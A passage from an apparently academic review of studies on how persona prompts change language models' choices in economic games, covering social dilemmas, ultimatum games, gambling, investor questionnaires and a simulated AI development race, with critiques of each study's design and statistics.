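where the last term is the discounted expected value of facing tomorrow's offer. Because death ends the income, δ here already includes the chance of surviving another day.

A sensible worker has one reservation wage, rejects every offer below it and accepts every offer above it, and never takes a job that pays less than the benefit. Cook and colleagues looked for such a threshold, allowing for occasional slips, and then for a δ that would explain it. Gemma 3 had a clear threshold nearly every time. Mistral v0.3 accepted almost anything, and essentially no δ could explain its choices. Every model produced some thresholds that no δ could explain, and two Phi 4 models trained for reasoning did worse than the ordinary Phi 4.

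Where δ could be estimated, its average was generally between 0.2 and 0.8. Taken literally, even 0.8 implies extreme impatience, since a dollar received in ten days would be worth about 11 cents today. I doubt that this measures patience. The prompt's instruction is to maximise lifetime income, which gives little reason to prefer early money. A higher risk of death should also make a worker less choosy, but it had no significant effect on the thresholds of any model except OLMo 2, which became choosier. The models were probably using a rule of thumb about what counts as a good offer.

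Personas explained very little of the variation here. The highest R² was 0.062, for Mistral Small 3.1, and Gemma 3's was 0.013. Describing the task as a job search instead of an asset sale raised Mistral Small 3.1's estimated δ by 0.46 and lowered OLMo 2's by 0.52. A control vector for risk tolerance shifted Phi 4's results over a wide range but had no effect on Gemma 3's.

### Reasons for the weaker persona effects

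Wang and colleagues compared every persona with the default assistant, whereas Cook and colleagues' R² measures differences among personas, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. If all 60 profiles had raised a model's offer by 10 percentage points, R² would still have been zero. Cook and colleagues compare offers with and without a persona only for Gemma 3.

Many pairs of personas can differ significantly even when R² is low. OLMo 2's R² is 0.029 after adjustment for the number of personas. At that value, if the personas' average offers follow a bell curve and a researcher ran 100 trials of each persona, roughly a third of all pairs would differ significantly before correction for multiple tests. Counting significant results would therefore make the personas' effect look much larger than R² does.

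The results also depend on the choice of models. The two studies had no models in common, and Gemma 3 differed substantially from others of similar size. Its R² is high partly because its answers were steady. When there is little noise, the same shift accounts for a larger share of the variation.

A long biography might dilute the occupation's effect, but length alone is a less convincing explanation because content evidently matters more. Einwiller and colleagues found that long system messages written for the DeepSeek and Grok chatbots made several models more generous, while one written for Claude had no significant effect.

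The most plausible difference in content is whether the persona relates to sharing. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* used paired generous and selfish prompts that differed by a single word. Llama-3.1-8B gave away 49.1 per cent of the money as a generous decision maker, 22.1 per cent as a selfish one and 46.4 per cent without a persona.

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, found something similar in games where players try to outguess each other. They gave personas different numbers of steps to reason ahead and fitted the mix of personas to human data from one game. That mix also predicted human choices in new games. Personas based on historical figures or Myers–Briggs personality types could sometimes be made to fit one game, but they didn't then predict choices in others.

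Relevance can't explain everything, though, because the mathematician's duties in Wang and colleagues' prompts are no more related to sharing than Kayla's office work. A mathematician persona may, however, lead a model to draw on textbook game theory in a way that a secretary persona doesn't.

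## Personas in social dilemmas and bargaining

In a dictator game, how much a player gives depends on what she values and how reliably she acts on those values. In a game with several rounds, her choice also depends on how far ahead she looks. A player who contributes little to a shared project may not care about other people, or she may have overlooked benefits that arrive later. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to separate these explanations by estimating preferences and imperfect decision-making together. They gave three language models personas that stated preferences, then had the models play three social dilemmas, games in which each player's private interest conflicts with the group's.

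### Selfishness or poor planning

Abels and colleagues assume that a player cares about her own total earnings X, her partner's total earnings Y, the gap between them, and an environmental outcome E. In simplified notation, her utility is

U = {m·[(1 − a)·X + a·Y] − q·|X − Y| + g·E} / 10.

The weight on money is m, and a is the share of m that goes to the partner's earnings. A purely selfish player has a = 0, and one who values both players' money equally has a = ½. The weight q is positive for a player who dislikes inequality and negative for one who likes it, and g is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of m, q and g must add up to 1, because choices reveal only relative priorities. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens each player receives per round, only sets the units.

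Suppose a player can keep 10 tokens or contribute them all to a project that pays her 6 tokens and her partner 9 in the next round. She cares only about money, so m = 1. The table shows how contributing would change the utility of three such players.

| Player | This round | Next round | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, looks ahead | −1.00 | +0.60 | −0.40 | Keeps the tokens |
| Values both equally, looks ahead | −0.50 | +0.75 | +0.25 | Contributes |
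| Values both equally, looks at this round only | −0.50 | ignored | −0.50 | Keeps the tokens |

The selfish player and the short-sighted player both decline to contribute, but for different reasons. A researcher can tell them apart by varying when the project pays out, because only the short-sighted player would contribute if the payout were immediate.

Generous contributions can be misleading in the same way, because a selfish player may also make them. The study's rules allow a public goods game in which each contributed token costs the contributor 0.4 tokens and gives the partner 0.8. If the game has two rounds and the partner copies the player's previous contribution, each token she contributes in the first round also brings her 0.8 tokens in the second. A completely selfish player who plans ahead will therefore contribute everything in the first round and nothing in the second.

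### Five kinds of imperfect choice

Abels and colleagues allow a player to depart from her best plan in five ways, each with its own parameter:

- *Decision precision*, β, is how reliably she picks the option that her preferences rank highest. At 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost always takes the best option.
- The *discount factor*, δ, runs from 0 to 1 and shrinks the value of later rounds.
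- *Short planning*, ω, is the probability that she considers only the current round.
- *Repetition*, b, is a pull towards her previous choice, or away from it if b is negative.
- The *lapse rate*, ε, is the probability that she picks any of the available options at random.

For a given way of planning, the probability of choosing x is proportional to exp(β·V(x) + b·R(x)). Here V(x) is the value of x to her, and R(x) is 1 if x repeats her last choice and 0 otherwise. The full rule mixes far-sighted choices, short-sighted choices and lapses:

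P(x) = (1 − ε)·[(1 − ω)·P_far(x) + ω·P_near(x)] + ε/n,

where n is the number of options, which is 11 in the games because players choose a whole number from 0 to 10.

In the two-option example, the far-sighted player who values both people equally gains 0.25 by contributing. If she has no other imperfections, she contributes 92 per cent of the time when β is 10 and 62 per cent of the time when β is 2. A β of 10 with a 30 per cent chance of short planning and a 10 per cent lapse rate gives 63 per cent, almost the same as with a β of 2 alone. Discounting could also stop her from contributing, since the project is worthwhile to her only if δ is above two-thirds.

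A single contribution rate therefore can't identify the cause. The experiment includes one-round games, in which planning is irrelevant, and repeats some scenarios to show how much the answers vary when nothing else changes. This helps separate the possible causes, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee a unique separation. Their prior assumptions also favour long planning and few lapses, so ambiguous choices will tend to count as evidence of preferences rather than mistakes.

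### Personas, games and elicitation tasks

The 24 personas combine instructions to care or not care about money and the environment, and to like, dislike or ignore inequality. Personas that care about money value only their own earnings, only other people's, or both equally. One persona cares about none of these things, so only the other 23 have target weights. A control condition has no persona. The prompts describe the priorities in words, and the model has to work out what they imply for each choice.

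The models were Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played against a scripted partner and knew the partner's rule, so a poor guess about the partner should not distort the estimates. The three games were:

- a two-player public goods game;
- a collective-risk dilemma, in which the players may lose some or all of the tokens they kept that round if their joint contribution misses a threshold;
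- a common-pool resource dilemma, in which players decide how much effort to spend extracting from a shared stock that regrows but can collapse.

For each type of game, Abels and colleagues drew 500 scenarios that differed in length (one to five rounds), starting inequality, environmental stakes and the partner's rule, among other things. They ran 100 scenarios ten times each and the other 400 once. That makes 1,400 games for each combination of model, persona and type of game, or 315,000 in total.

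The models also completed 15 elicitation tasks, which measure preferences through one-off choices. Ten were established instruments, including dictator-style choices and budget tasks, and five were new. In some tasks, the model chose between tokens for itself and tokens for an environmental cause. The researchers fitted the same utility function to these answers, allowing only for limited precision and lapses.

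### How closely the estimates matched the instructions

The table compares the weights that the researchers intended with the average estimates across models and personas.

| Weight | Intended | Estimated from games | Estimated from elicitation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the money weight, a | 0 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| | 1 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| Inequality, q | −1 | −0.988 | −0.967 |
| | −0.5 | −0.270 | −0.338 |
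| | 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Money, m | 0 | 0.085 | 0.016 |
| | 0.333 | 0.471 | 0.293 |
| | 0.5 | 0.484 | 0.346 |
| | 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |
| Environment, g | 0 | 0.029 | 0.209 |
| | 1 | 0.762 | 0.945 |

The models followed the extreme instructions well, including some odd ones. When told to care only about making the payoff gap as large as possible, they made choices that fit almost no other goal. The correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks.

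Those correlations overstate the match at intermediate values. In the games, personas meant to give money a third of the weight and personas meant to give it half had nearly the same average estimate. The researchers also translated the prompts into numerical targets themselves. The prompt for one persona that is supposed to weigh money and the environment equally includes the statement that "environmental consequences receive particularly strong consideration". A model that gave the environment more than half the weight could reasonably be seen as following that instruction. Each persona had only one wording, so the study can't show how much such phrases matter.

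The purely environmental persona diverged most. Its estimated environmental weight was 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.879 in the public goods game, but only 0.423 in the common-pool dilemma. The rules of that game may partly explain the low weight. If the stock is at its maximum of 25, regrows by 10 each round, and the partner spends 3 units of effort, the model can spend anything from 0 to 7 units and the stock will still return to 25. A player who cares only about the environment has no reason to prefer one of those choices, so the fitted weights may reflect whatever else influenced the model's choice.

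In the elicitation tasks, the low money estimate of 0.626 for purely material personas may come from the scoring. One in three of these personas cares only about other people's earnings, but in environmental tasks with no human recipient, the utility function still applies the whole money weight to the model's own tokens. Such a persona has no reason to keep the tokens, but if it donates them, the fit counts this as concern for the environment.

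However, some of the differences from the targets are not estimation error. Abels and colleagues fitted their model to some scenarios and used it to predict choices in others. It predicted better than a version that kept the intended weights and re-estimated only the five imperfections, so the language models evidently departed from the intended weights in regular ways. It also predicted better than a version that estimated preferences freely but assumed almost perfect planning and choice, so the imperfections matter too.

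### From one task to another

Without a persona, the models looked much more generous in the elicitation tasks than in the games. In the elicitation tasks, the estimated weight on the partner's money was about the same as on the model's own, and the weight on the environment was high. In all three games, the weight on the partner's money was close to zero, and the weight on the environment was lower.

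Poor planning can't be the whole explanation. The researchers used the elicitation estimates to predict choices in the last round of each game, where there is no future to plan for. Every model earned more for itself than predicted in every game. Muse and Qwen did so most clearly in the public goods game, where they left their partners with low payoffs.

The two settings differ in other ways that could affect how altruistically a model behaves. A partner who announces a mechanical rule may seem less like a person than the anonymous recipient of a gift. The elicitation tasks represented the environment as a charity or a retired emission permit, while the games represented it as a number of "environmental outcome units". The gap suggests that a model's altruism in a dictator game may not predict its altruism elsewhere, but the cause of the gap is still unknown.

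Estimates carried over better between games. For the environment and money, a persona's weights in one game generally correlated more strongly with its weights in another game than with the elicitation estimates, and about as strongly as with the intended weights. Some departures from the instructions therefore recur across games. A persona that makes a model dislike inequality less than intended in one game tends to do so in the others.

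Abels and colleagues also used everything they had fitted in one game, including the model's imperfections, to predict choices in another. In most comparisons, this predicted the exact choice more often than assuming that the model acted optimally on the intended weights. The collective-risk dilemma was the best source of predictions for all three models. But the assumption of optimal play is a weak baseline because it allows for practically no errors. A stronger baseline would combine the intended weights with the imperfections estimated in the first game. Comparing against it would show whether the transferred preferences add anything beyond knowing roughly how error-prone the model is.

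### Whether personas changed precision

Abels and colleagues estimated decision precision and lapse rates for every persona but don't report these estimates separately. Their results show that personas changed preferences and that allowing for imperfect choice helps predict behaviour, but not whether an altruistic persona, for example, chose less reliably than a selfish one.

To settle this, it would be better to compare how often each persona is predicted to choose its best option in the same scenarios than to compare β, because precision depends on the scale of utility. An extra token for the model adds 0.1 to a selfish persona's utility if the money weight is 1, but only 0.033 if the weight is one-third. With the smaller weight, β must be three times as large for the persona to choose between amounts of money equally reliably.

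Precision also differs from the CCEI because it measures how reliably choices follow the function that the researchers fitted, rather than whether any function could explain them. The function above is piecewise linear, with a kink at equal payoffs, so on a budget line it is highest when the chooser keeps everything, gives everything or equalises the payoffs. It can't represent someone who always splits the points 50:50, whatever the exchange rate, so that person would appear imprecise despite having a CCEI of 1. A persona could therefore lower estimated precision just by moving a model towards a rule that the function doesn't cover.

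The elicitation tasks include 50 budget lines for dividing tokens with another person. The researchers could use those choices to calculate a CCEI for each persona and compare it with the estimated precision. This would connect the study directly to Wang and colleagues' budget experiments.

### Stakeholder roles with visible payoffs

Personas can also conflict with the incentives in a game. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four copies of a model play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a group of citizens. Each made one choice, such as whether to pollute or produce cleanly. The researchers measured how often the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could have gained by changing only its own choice.

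In 12 of the 53 scenarios, polluting, not regulating, not campaigning and buying cheap goods formed an equilibrium. In one of these, the industrialist earned at least 9.5 by polluting and at most 3 by producing cleanly, whatever the others did. In the other 41, the equilibrium was for all four players to choose the green option. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with and without personas, and with the payoffs either listed in full or only implied by a story. The table shows how often the models reached an equilibrium when they could see the payoffs.

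| Model | Polluting scenarios, persona | Polluting scenarios, no persona | Green scenarios, persona | Green scenarios, no persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 90.0% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 65.0% | 97.6% | 52.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 90.2% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 93.2% |

For the Qwen models, changing the framing clearly changed the outcome, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress behaviour that follows the payoffs, and that choosing a persona amounts to choosing which equilibrium a simulation will produce.

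The design doesn't isolate the persona's effect, however. According to the paper's appendix, agents without a persona were called "Player i" instead of by a role's name, and were told to use the payoff information and choose by Nash equilibrium reasoning. Some of the 90-point difference for Qwen2.5-32B may come from those instructions.

The green scenarios also fit poorly with the idea that removing personas makes models follow payoffs. A model that followed payoffs should have reached the green equilibrium too, but Qwen2.5-32B did so in only 34 of 205 runs. Part of this large drop comes from the measure, which requires all four players to choose the equilibrium action. If each independently did so 64 per cent of the time, the group would succeed only about 17 per cent of the time. Similarly, a score of 0 in the polluting scenarios does not mean that every persona ignored its payoffs, since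 one activist who always refused to pollute would be enough to produce it. The paper gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B, playing the industrialist, cites the payoffs and pollutes.

An activist who campaigns at a loss hasn't necessarily made a mistake either. The persona prompt describes a player who coordinates "pressure for ambitious climate action", which is close to stating a preference. In the utility function above, the persona adds an environmental weight that the payoff table may leave out. Equilibrium rates can't distinguish a player with that preference from one who misread the table.

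The paper's figures on which equilibrium the models reached are less reliable. For Qwen2.5-32B with visible payoffs and no persona, the main text gives the polluting share of equilibria as 88.6 per cent, but the counts in the appendix, 54 of 88, give 61 per cent.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven wordings of the personas, ranging from a bare job label to a strongly ideological description. Across the wordings, each scenario produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different types of outcome. Manoranjan and Gaikwad attribute this variation to the wording rather than to chance, but the test they cite compares the models with one another. Repeating a single wording seven times would show how much variation to expect from sampling alone. One wording told agents to maximise their payoff and treat the persona as style. Comparing it with the default persona would be a much cleaner test of whether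 identity overrides incentives.

### Dark personalities in the ultimatum game

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) used a series of increasingly selfish personas based on the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of the tendency to put one's own interests first at other people's expense. The level 1 persona values fairness and cooperation above personal gain, while the level 5 persona pursues its own interests ruthlessly and may enjoy other people's suffering.

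Seventeen open-weight models played an ultimatum game over 40 euros. The proposer could offer an even split or keep 32 euros and offer 8. The responder always faced the offer of 8 euros.

| Persona level | Proposers offering an even split | Responders accepting 8 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 69% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 5 | 17% | 75% |

Ferraz and colleagues' conclusion that personality prompts changed the offers is well supported, since all 17 models made fewer fair offers as the persona became darker. Their claim that the prompts did not change the responses is too strong. Acceptance rose by 23 percentage points between levels 1 and 3 and then fell by 16, so the personas did affect responders, though without a steady trend. In Wang and colleagues' study, occupational and demographic personas had also often shifted responders' choices.

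The utility function that Abels and colleagues use helps explain why a trend might be missing. Accepting gives the responder 8 euros and the proposer 32, while rejecting gives both nothing. A selfish responder accepts to get the 8 euros, and an altruistic one accepts so that the proposer gets 32. Only a responder who dislikes the gap of 24 euros has a reason to reject. If she otherwise cares only about her own money, she rejects when the inequality weight q is above 0.25. If she cares about both players' money equally, q must be above about 0.45. A scale from kind to ruthless changes several of these weights at once, so acceptance may not consistently rise or fall along it.

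This also weakens the paper's argument about the models' explanations. As the personas became darker, the share of justifications containing the word "fairness" fell from 89 per cent to 9 per cent, and responders as well as proposers used more language of self-interest. Ferraz and colleagues see a disconnect between the responders' reasoning and their behaviour. But a cooperative persona and a ruthless one can accept the same 8 euros for different reasons, in which case the explanations should change while the choice stays the same.

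More specific prompts moved responders in the expected direction. In a test with five models, the researchers told low-level personas that they felt compelled to punish unfair treatment, and high-level ones that 8 euros is better than nothing. The correlation between persona level and acceptance rose from −0.29 to 0.46. These prompts nearly dictate the answer, so the result shows that responders can follow an instruction when it clearly implies a choice.

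The smooth decline in fair offers comes partly from averaging across models. Twelve of the 17 models made the selfish offer more than 99 per cent of the time at the higher levels, and many switched abruptly from fair to selfish. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which the researchers tested on a smaller scale, always offered an even split at levels 1 and 2 and never did at levels 3 to 5. A model that switches this way has high decision precision and a preference that crosses a threshold. When models have different thresholds, their average falls gradually even if no single model's offers do.

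The paper also compares the models with more than 4,000 people, but its account of the human responders is inconsistent. According to the introduction, people with darker personalities accepted unfair offers more often, but in the results they accepted them less often. Among human proposers, for whom there is no such inconsistency, the share making fair offers fell from 90 per cent at the lowest level of dark personality to 34 per cent at the highest, a smaller drop than in the models.

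### Repeated play and board games

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 personas, including a trusting young woman, an unemployed man in debt and a charming man who always looks for profit. Four small open-weight models played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in Portuguese, against GPT-4.1 mini. Backstories had less room to affect choices here because both players chose to split in about 74 per cent of rounds, and two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3, split in every round of most sessions.

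Personas with prosocial or principled backgrounds cooperated most consistently, while "analytical" ones were more likely to exploit their partner. But the analytical group contained only two personas, and Leon and colleagues ran each persona once per model at each of two temperatures. Repeated cooperation also doesn't necessarily reflect prosocial motives. If both players always split, each earns 3 points a round, while stealing can earn 5 once and then provoke retaliation that leaves both with 1. A selfish player who plans ahead may therefore split. A model that repeats its last choice may also keep splitting.

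In more complicated games, a model may lack the skill to act on its persona. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested six models on 480 positions from Ludo, a dice game in which each player races four pieces around a board. The prompt contained either no persona or an instruction to be aggressive, greedy, safe or unforgiving. It gave the rules but not a list of legal moves. Without a persona, Qwen-2.5-7B chose an illegal move about 40 per cent of the time. The six models chose the same move as a program that searches several moves ahead, but only in 40 to 46 per cent of positions.

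The models also had strong tendencies of their own. When they could either capture an opponent's piece or bring one of their own home, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually brought its piece home, while DeepSeek-Chat always captured. An aggressive persona could therefore hardly make DeepSeek-Chat more aggressive in those positions. A model that takes a risk under a "safe" persona may be ignoring the instruction or misjudging which square is safe. Jain and Kumar ran the models at a temperature of 0, so the answers have little random variation from which to estimate decision precision.

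## Personas and risk taking in gambling, investment and race games

Four experiments show both the direction and the size of personas' effects on attitudes to risk, while Wang and colleagues' bomb risk results don't show which personas made a model take more risks. The personas in the four experiments range from plain descriptions of real people to explicit instructions about risk, which helps explain why the results seem to conflict.

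The experiments also measure different things. A stated risk attitude is what a chooser reports about herself, for instance in a questionnaire, while an inferred one is what a researcher estimates from her choices. The two can differ, as when someone who calls herself cautious buys lottery tickets every week.

### Rich and poor gamblers

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play three simulated slot machines. In each round the model could bet or stop for good, and a winning bet paid back double. One machine paid out 50 per cent of the time and another 35 per cent. The third started at 40 per cent and became more likely to pay out after each loss. The model did not know the odds. Each persona played 50 sessions of up to 50 rounds on each machine.

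| Persona | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Mean rounds | Median rounds | Mean bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 10,000 dollars | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 | 1 | 9.64 dollars |
| Middle | 500 dollars | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 | 5 | 22.48 dollars |
| Poor | 50 dollars | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 | 50 | 6.74 dollars |

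The mean bets are misleading because they count each decision to stop as a bet of zero. The rich persona made 166 decisions but apparently only 16 bets, averaging 100 dollars each. These were the largest bets of the three personas, although Dubedy describes the middle persona as betting the most. As a share of the starting balance, the poor persona's bets were the largest at about 13.5 per cent, followed by the middle persona's at about 5 per cent and the rich persona's at 1 per cent.

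The poor persona's average session length of 37.4 rounds depends partly on the round limit and the machines. The persona made 5,609 decisions, of which 5,604 seem to have been bets, so it chose to stop only about five times in 150 sessions. Nearly all the other sessions must have ended at the 50-round limit or when the money ran out. A higher limit would probably have widened the gap between the personas.

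The model also had to label its strategy with each decision. The rich and middle personas almost always chose "risk-averse", while the poor persona chose "risk-seeking" in about 85 per cent of rounds.

The prompt told the poor persona to take risks and the rich one to avoid them, which undermines Dubedy's argument that GPT-4.1 reproduced the predictions of prospect theory without being told to. In that theory, people judge outcomes against a reference point, and they tend to avoid risk when they are above it and seek risk when they are below it. A player who starts with only 50 dollars hasn't lost anything yet, so the theory predicts risk seeking only if her reference point is higher than that, and the experiment didn't establish GPT-4.1's reference point.

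### Wealth or instruction

Each balance came with its own goal, so the gambling data alone can't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of the goal. Dubedy acknowledges that the balances differ by a factor of 200 and suggests adding intermediate ones. The two effects would still be mixed if each new balance also had its own goal. A better design would pair each of the three balances with each of the three goals, making nine personas.

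Related work suggests that the instruction to "take calculated risks" could have had a large effect by itself. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Lee, Shin and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4.1-mini, a series of gambles that all lost money on average. The prompts said nothing about being rich or poor. When a model was asked to set its own profit target, it went bankrupt in about 36 per cent of investment games, compared with 19 per cent otherwise. The models also chose the most variable gamble more often, even though its expected loss was the same as the least variable gamble's. An instruction to maximise the reward had no such effect, so the wording of a goal matters. "Take calculated risks" differs from both instructions, but it is at least as direct an invitation to gamble.

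A questionnaire shows the effect of wealth without a goal more clearly. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B the form that the brokerage Charles Schwab uses to assess its clients. Five of its seven questions produce a risk tolerance score. The researchers changed only the first line of the prompt, for example to "Suppose you are an individual with below average wealth", and repeated the questionnaire 100 times for each version.

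| Persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor (default) | 24.68 | 20.00 | 19.68 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.18 | 8.05 | 7.13 |
| Average wealth | 19.20 | 17.00 | 18.51 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.56 | 31.00 | 30.81 |
| No investing experience | 9.64 | 9.00 | 5.15 |
| Some investing experience | 24.73 | 20.00 | 23.24 |
| Professional experience | 26.78 | 26.04 | 24.09 |
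| In their 20s | 29.86 | 24.09 | 23.33 |
| In their 50s | 19.87 | 21.05 | 15.20 |
| Risk-averse | 11.42 | 9.70 | 8.95 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.73 | 17.90 | 21.83 |
| Risk-seeking | 38.96 | 34.00 | 38.53 |

Poorer personas scored much lower in all three models, the opposite of the slot machine pattern. Moving from below-average to above-average wealth raised the score by 16 points for GPT-4o, 23 for Gemini and 24 for Llama. If GPT-4.1 has similar associations, the instruction caused the poor gambler's long sessions despite the low balance. That is the most plausible reading, but the comparison involves different models and tasks, and the slot machine measured actions rather than self-reports.

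Personas described as professional investors scored 17 to 19 points higher than those with no experience, and most of that difference was between having no experience and having some. Age had a smaller effect, with a gap between personas in their 20s and those in their 50s of 10 points for GPT-4o, 8 for Llama and 3 for Gemini. Replacing "risk-averse" with "risk-seeking" caused the largest changes, of 24 to 30 points, but those descriptions nearly specify the answers to the questionnaire.

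Some of the persona descriptions also partly determine the answers to the questionnaire. One scored question asks how much the investor knows about investing, and another asks which investments she has owned. To stay in character, a persona with no experience must give low-scoring answers to both, even if it would be willing to gamble its savings. The score therefore mixes risk attitude with facts from the prompt.

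The default prompt is also an imperfect baseline, because it begins "Suppose you are an individual investor" and the wealth prompts drop the word "investor". This may partly explain why GPT-4o scored 5 points lower with the average-wealth prompt than with the default. Comparisons between wealth levels avoid this problem, because all three wealth prompts leave the word out.

### Stated attitudes and actual choices

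A persona can change a model's answers about itself without changing its behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models a persona with strong self-regulation, meaning self-control and the ability to pursue goals. The models then described themselves as more self-regulated. They also played a card game in which they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, and were told that good cards would earn points and bad ones would lose points. Their risk taking did not differ significantly from that of models with default personas in any of the three versions of the prompt.

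This is a reason not to assume that Cho and colleagues' poorer investors would also choose safer gambles. But it doesn't prove that the persona had no effect on the card game, and self-control is only indirectly related to risk.

In each round of Dubedy's experiment, the model placed a bet and gave a risk score from 0 to 100. The scores averaged 17.5 for the rich persona, 40.2 for the middle one and 63.4 for the poor one, in line with how long each played. Within the poor persona's sessions, however, higher scores went with smaller bets (a correlation of −0.41). Dubedy treats this as an inconsistency between the model's stated risk attitude and its betting.

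The score and the bets may be consistent, because the score could describe how dangerous the situation is rather than how much risk the player wants. A gambler with only 10 dollars left might reasonably bet less and also call the situation riskier. Comparing the score with the share of the current balance that the player bets would be a fairer test.

### Risk personas in a development race

Personas that state a risk preference directly have the largest effects on behaviour. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play companies racing to develop AI. The two-player version copies a game that Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

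In each round, both companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5. Unsafe also earns more immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. When it ends, the company in front wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are level.

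A company that wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum chance of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The table shows average earnings for a company that makes the same choice in every round of a nine-round race, which is the average length.

| Maximum risk and choice | Opponent always Safe | Opponent always Unsafe |
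|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent, Safe | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| 10 per cent, Unsafe | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 90 per cent, Safe | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| 90 per cent, Unsafe | 12.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Unsafe has the higher average payoff whatever the opponent does. When it is 90 per cent, Safe is far better against a Safe opponent, but Unsafe is still slightly better against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe choice may therefore reflect what a player expects her opponent to do rather than a taste for risk.

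That may be why people's risk preferences predicted so little. Before the race, Fernández Domingos and Han asked each participant to pick one of six gambles of increasing risk. The data did not support their preregistered hypothesis that this choice would predict Unsafe play. Using the same data, Pham and colleagues found a correlation of −0.015 among 341 participants. A sample of that size puts the true correlation between about −0.12 and 0.09, which rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. In exploratory analyses, people responded more clearly to the race itself. They were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and they tended to choose it more often when behind.

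Pham and colleagues turned the scale of six gambles into six personas for the models, from very cautious to very bold, and put one in each prompt. The table shows how much more often each model chose Unsafe with the boldest persona than with the most cautious one.

| Model | Increase in Unsafe choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8 |
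| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.3 |

These comparisons are between personas, so the presence of extra text alone can't explain the differences. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.6 Terra went from almost never choosing Unsafe to almost always choosing it.

Pham and colleagues treat the persona as a policy instruction, or a direction about how to play, rather than a trait. The human score measures a disposition that each participant brought to the experiment, whereas the researchers wrote the persona into the prompt and could replace it before the next race. If changing one line of the prompt turns a model from extremely cautious to extremely bold, its choices have not revealed a stable preference of its own. Models may still have default tendencies. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*,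 found that five of six models without personas kept the same relative order of caution across three tasks.

The human correlation and the models' percentage-point changes therefore measure different effects. The closest human equivalent of a persona would be telling participants how much risk to take. Many would presumably comply, regardless of how they had chosen among the six gambles.

A model told to avoid risk could also follow the instruction without understanding the game, by picking the option called "Safe". In races with three to five companies, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 3 per cent of the time with the two most cautious personas and about 99 per cent with the two boldest, almost regardless of whether it was ahead or behind. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B, which is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time but calculated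 expected payoffs correctly only 16.7 per cent of the time. In another test, they replaced the option labels with P and Q. Doing the same with the six personas would help show whether models given these personas respond to the payoffs or to the word "Safe".

### Constant relative risk aversion

The fourth experiment used personas that described real people without specifying how much risk to take. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), Song, Liu and colleagues used surveys in which 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing chose between lotteries. The researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each respondent's age, gender, city, education and income, and asked the models to make the same choices.

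To compare the answers, they assumed that a payoff x has the utility

U(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r),

or the logarithm of x when r is 1. A chooser with r = 0 cares only about the average payoff, one with a positive r is averse to risk, and one with a negative r seeks it. Chen and colleagues fitted the same kind of function in their risk task, but there r was the exponent, and here it is risk aversion itself. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion because multiplying all the payoffs by the same number does not change any choice. The Hong Kong lotteries were the Sydney ones multiplied by 100, so a given r predicts the same answers in both cities.

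One Sydney question offered a sure payment of 6 or a gamble with equal chances of 0.5 and 20. The average payoff from the gamble is 10.25. To predict a choice, find the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that would have the same utility. The average r estimated from Sydney's real respondents was 0.420, so the exponent is 0.58:
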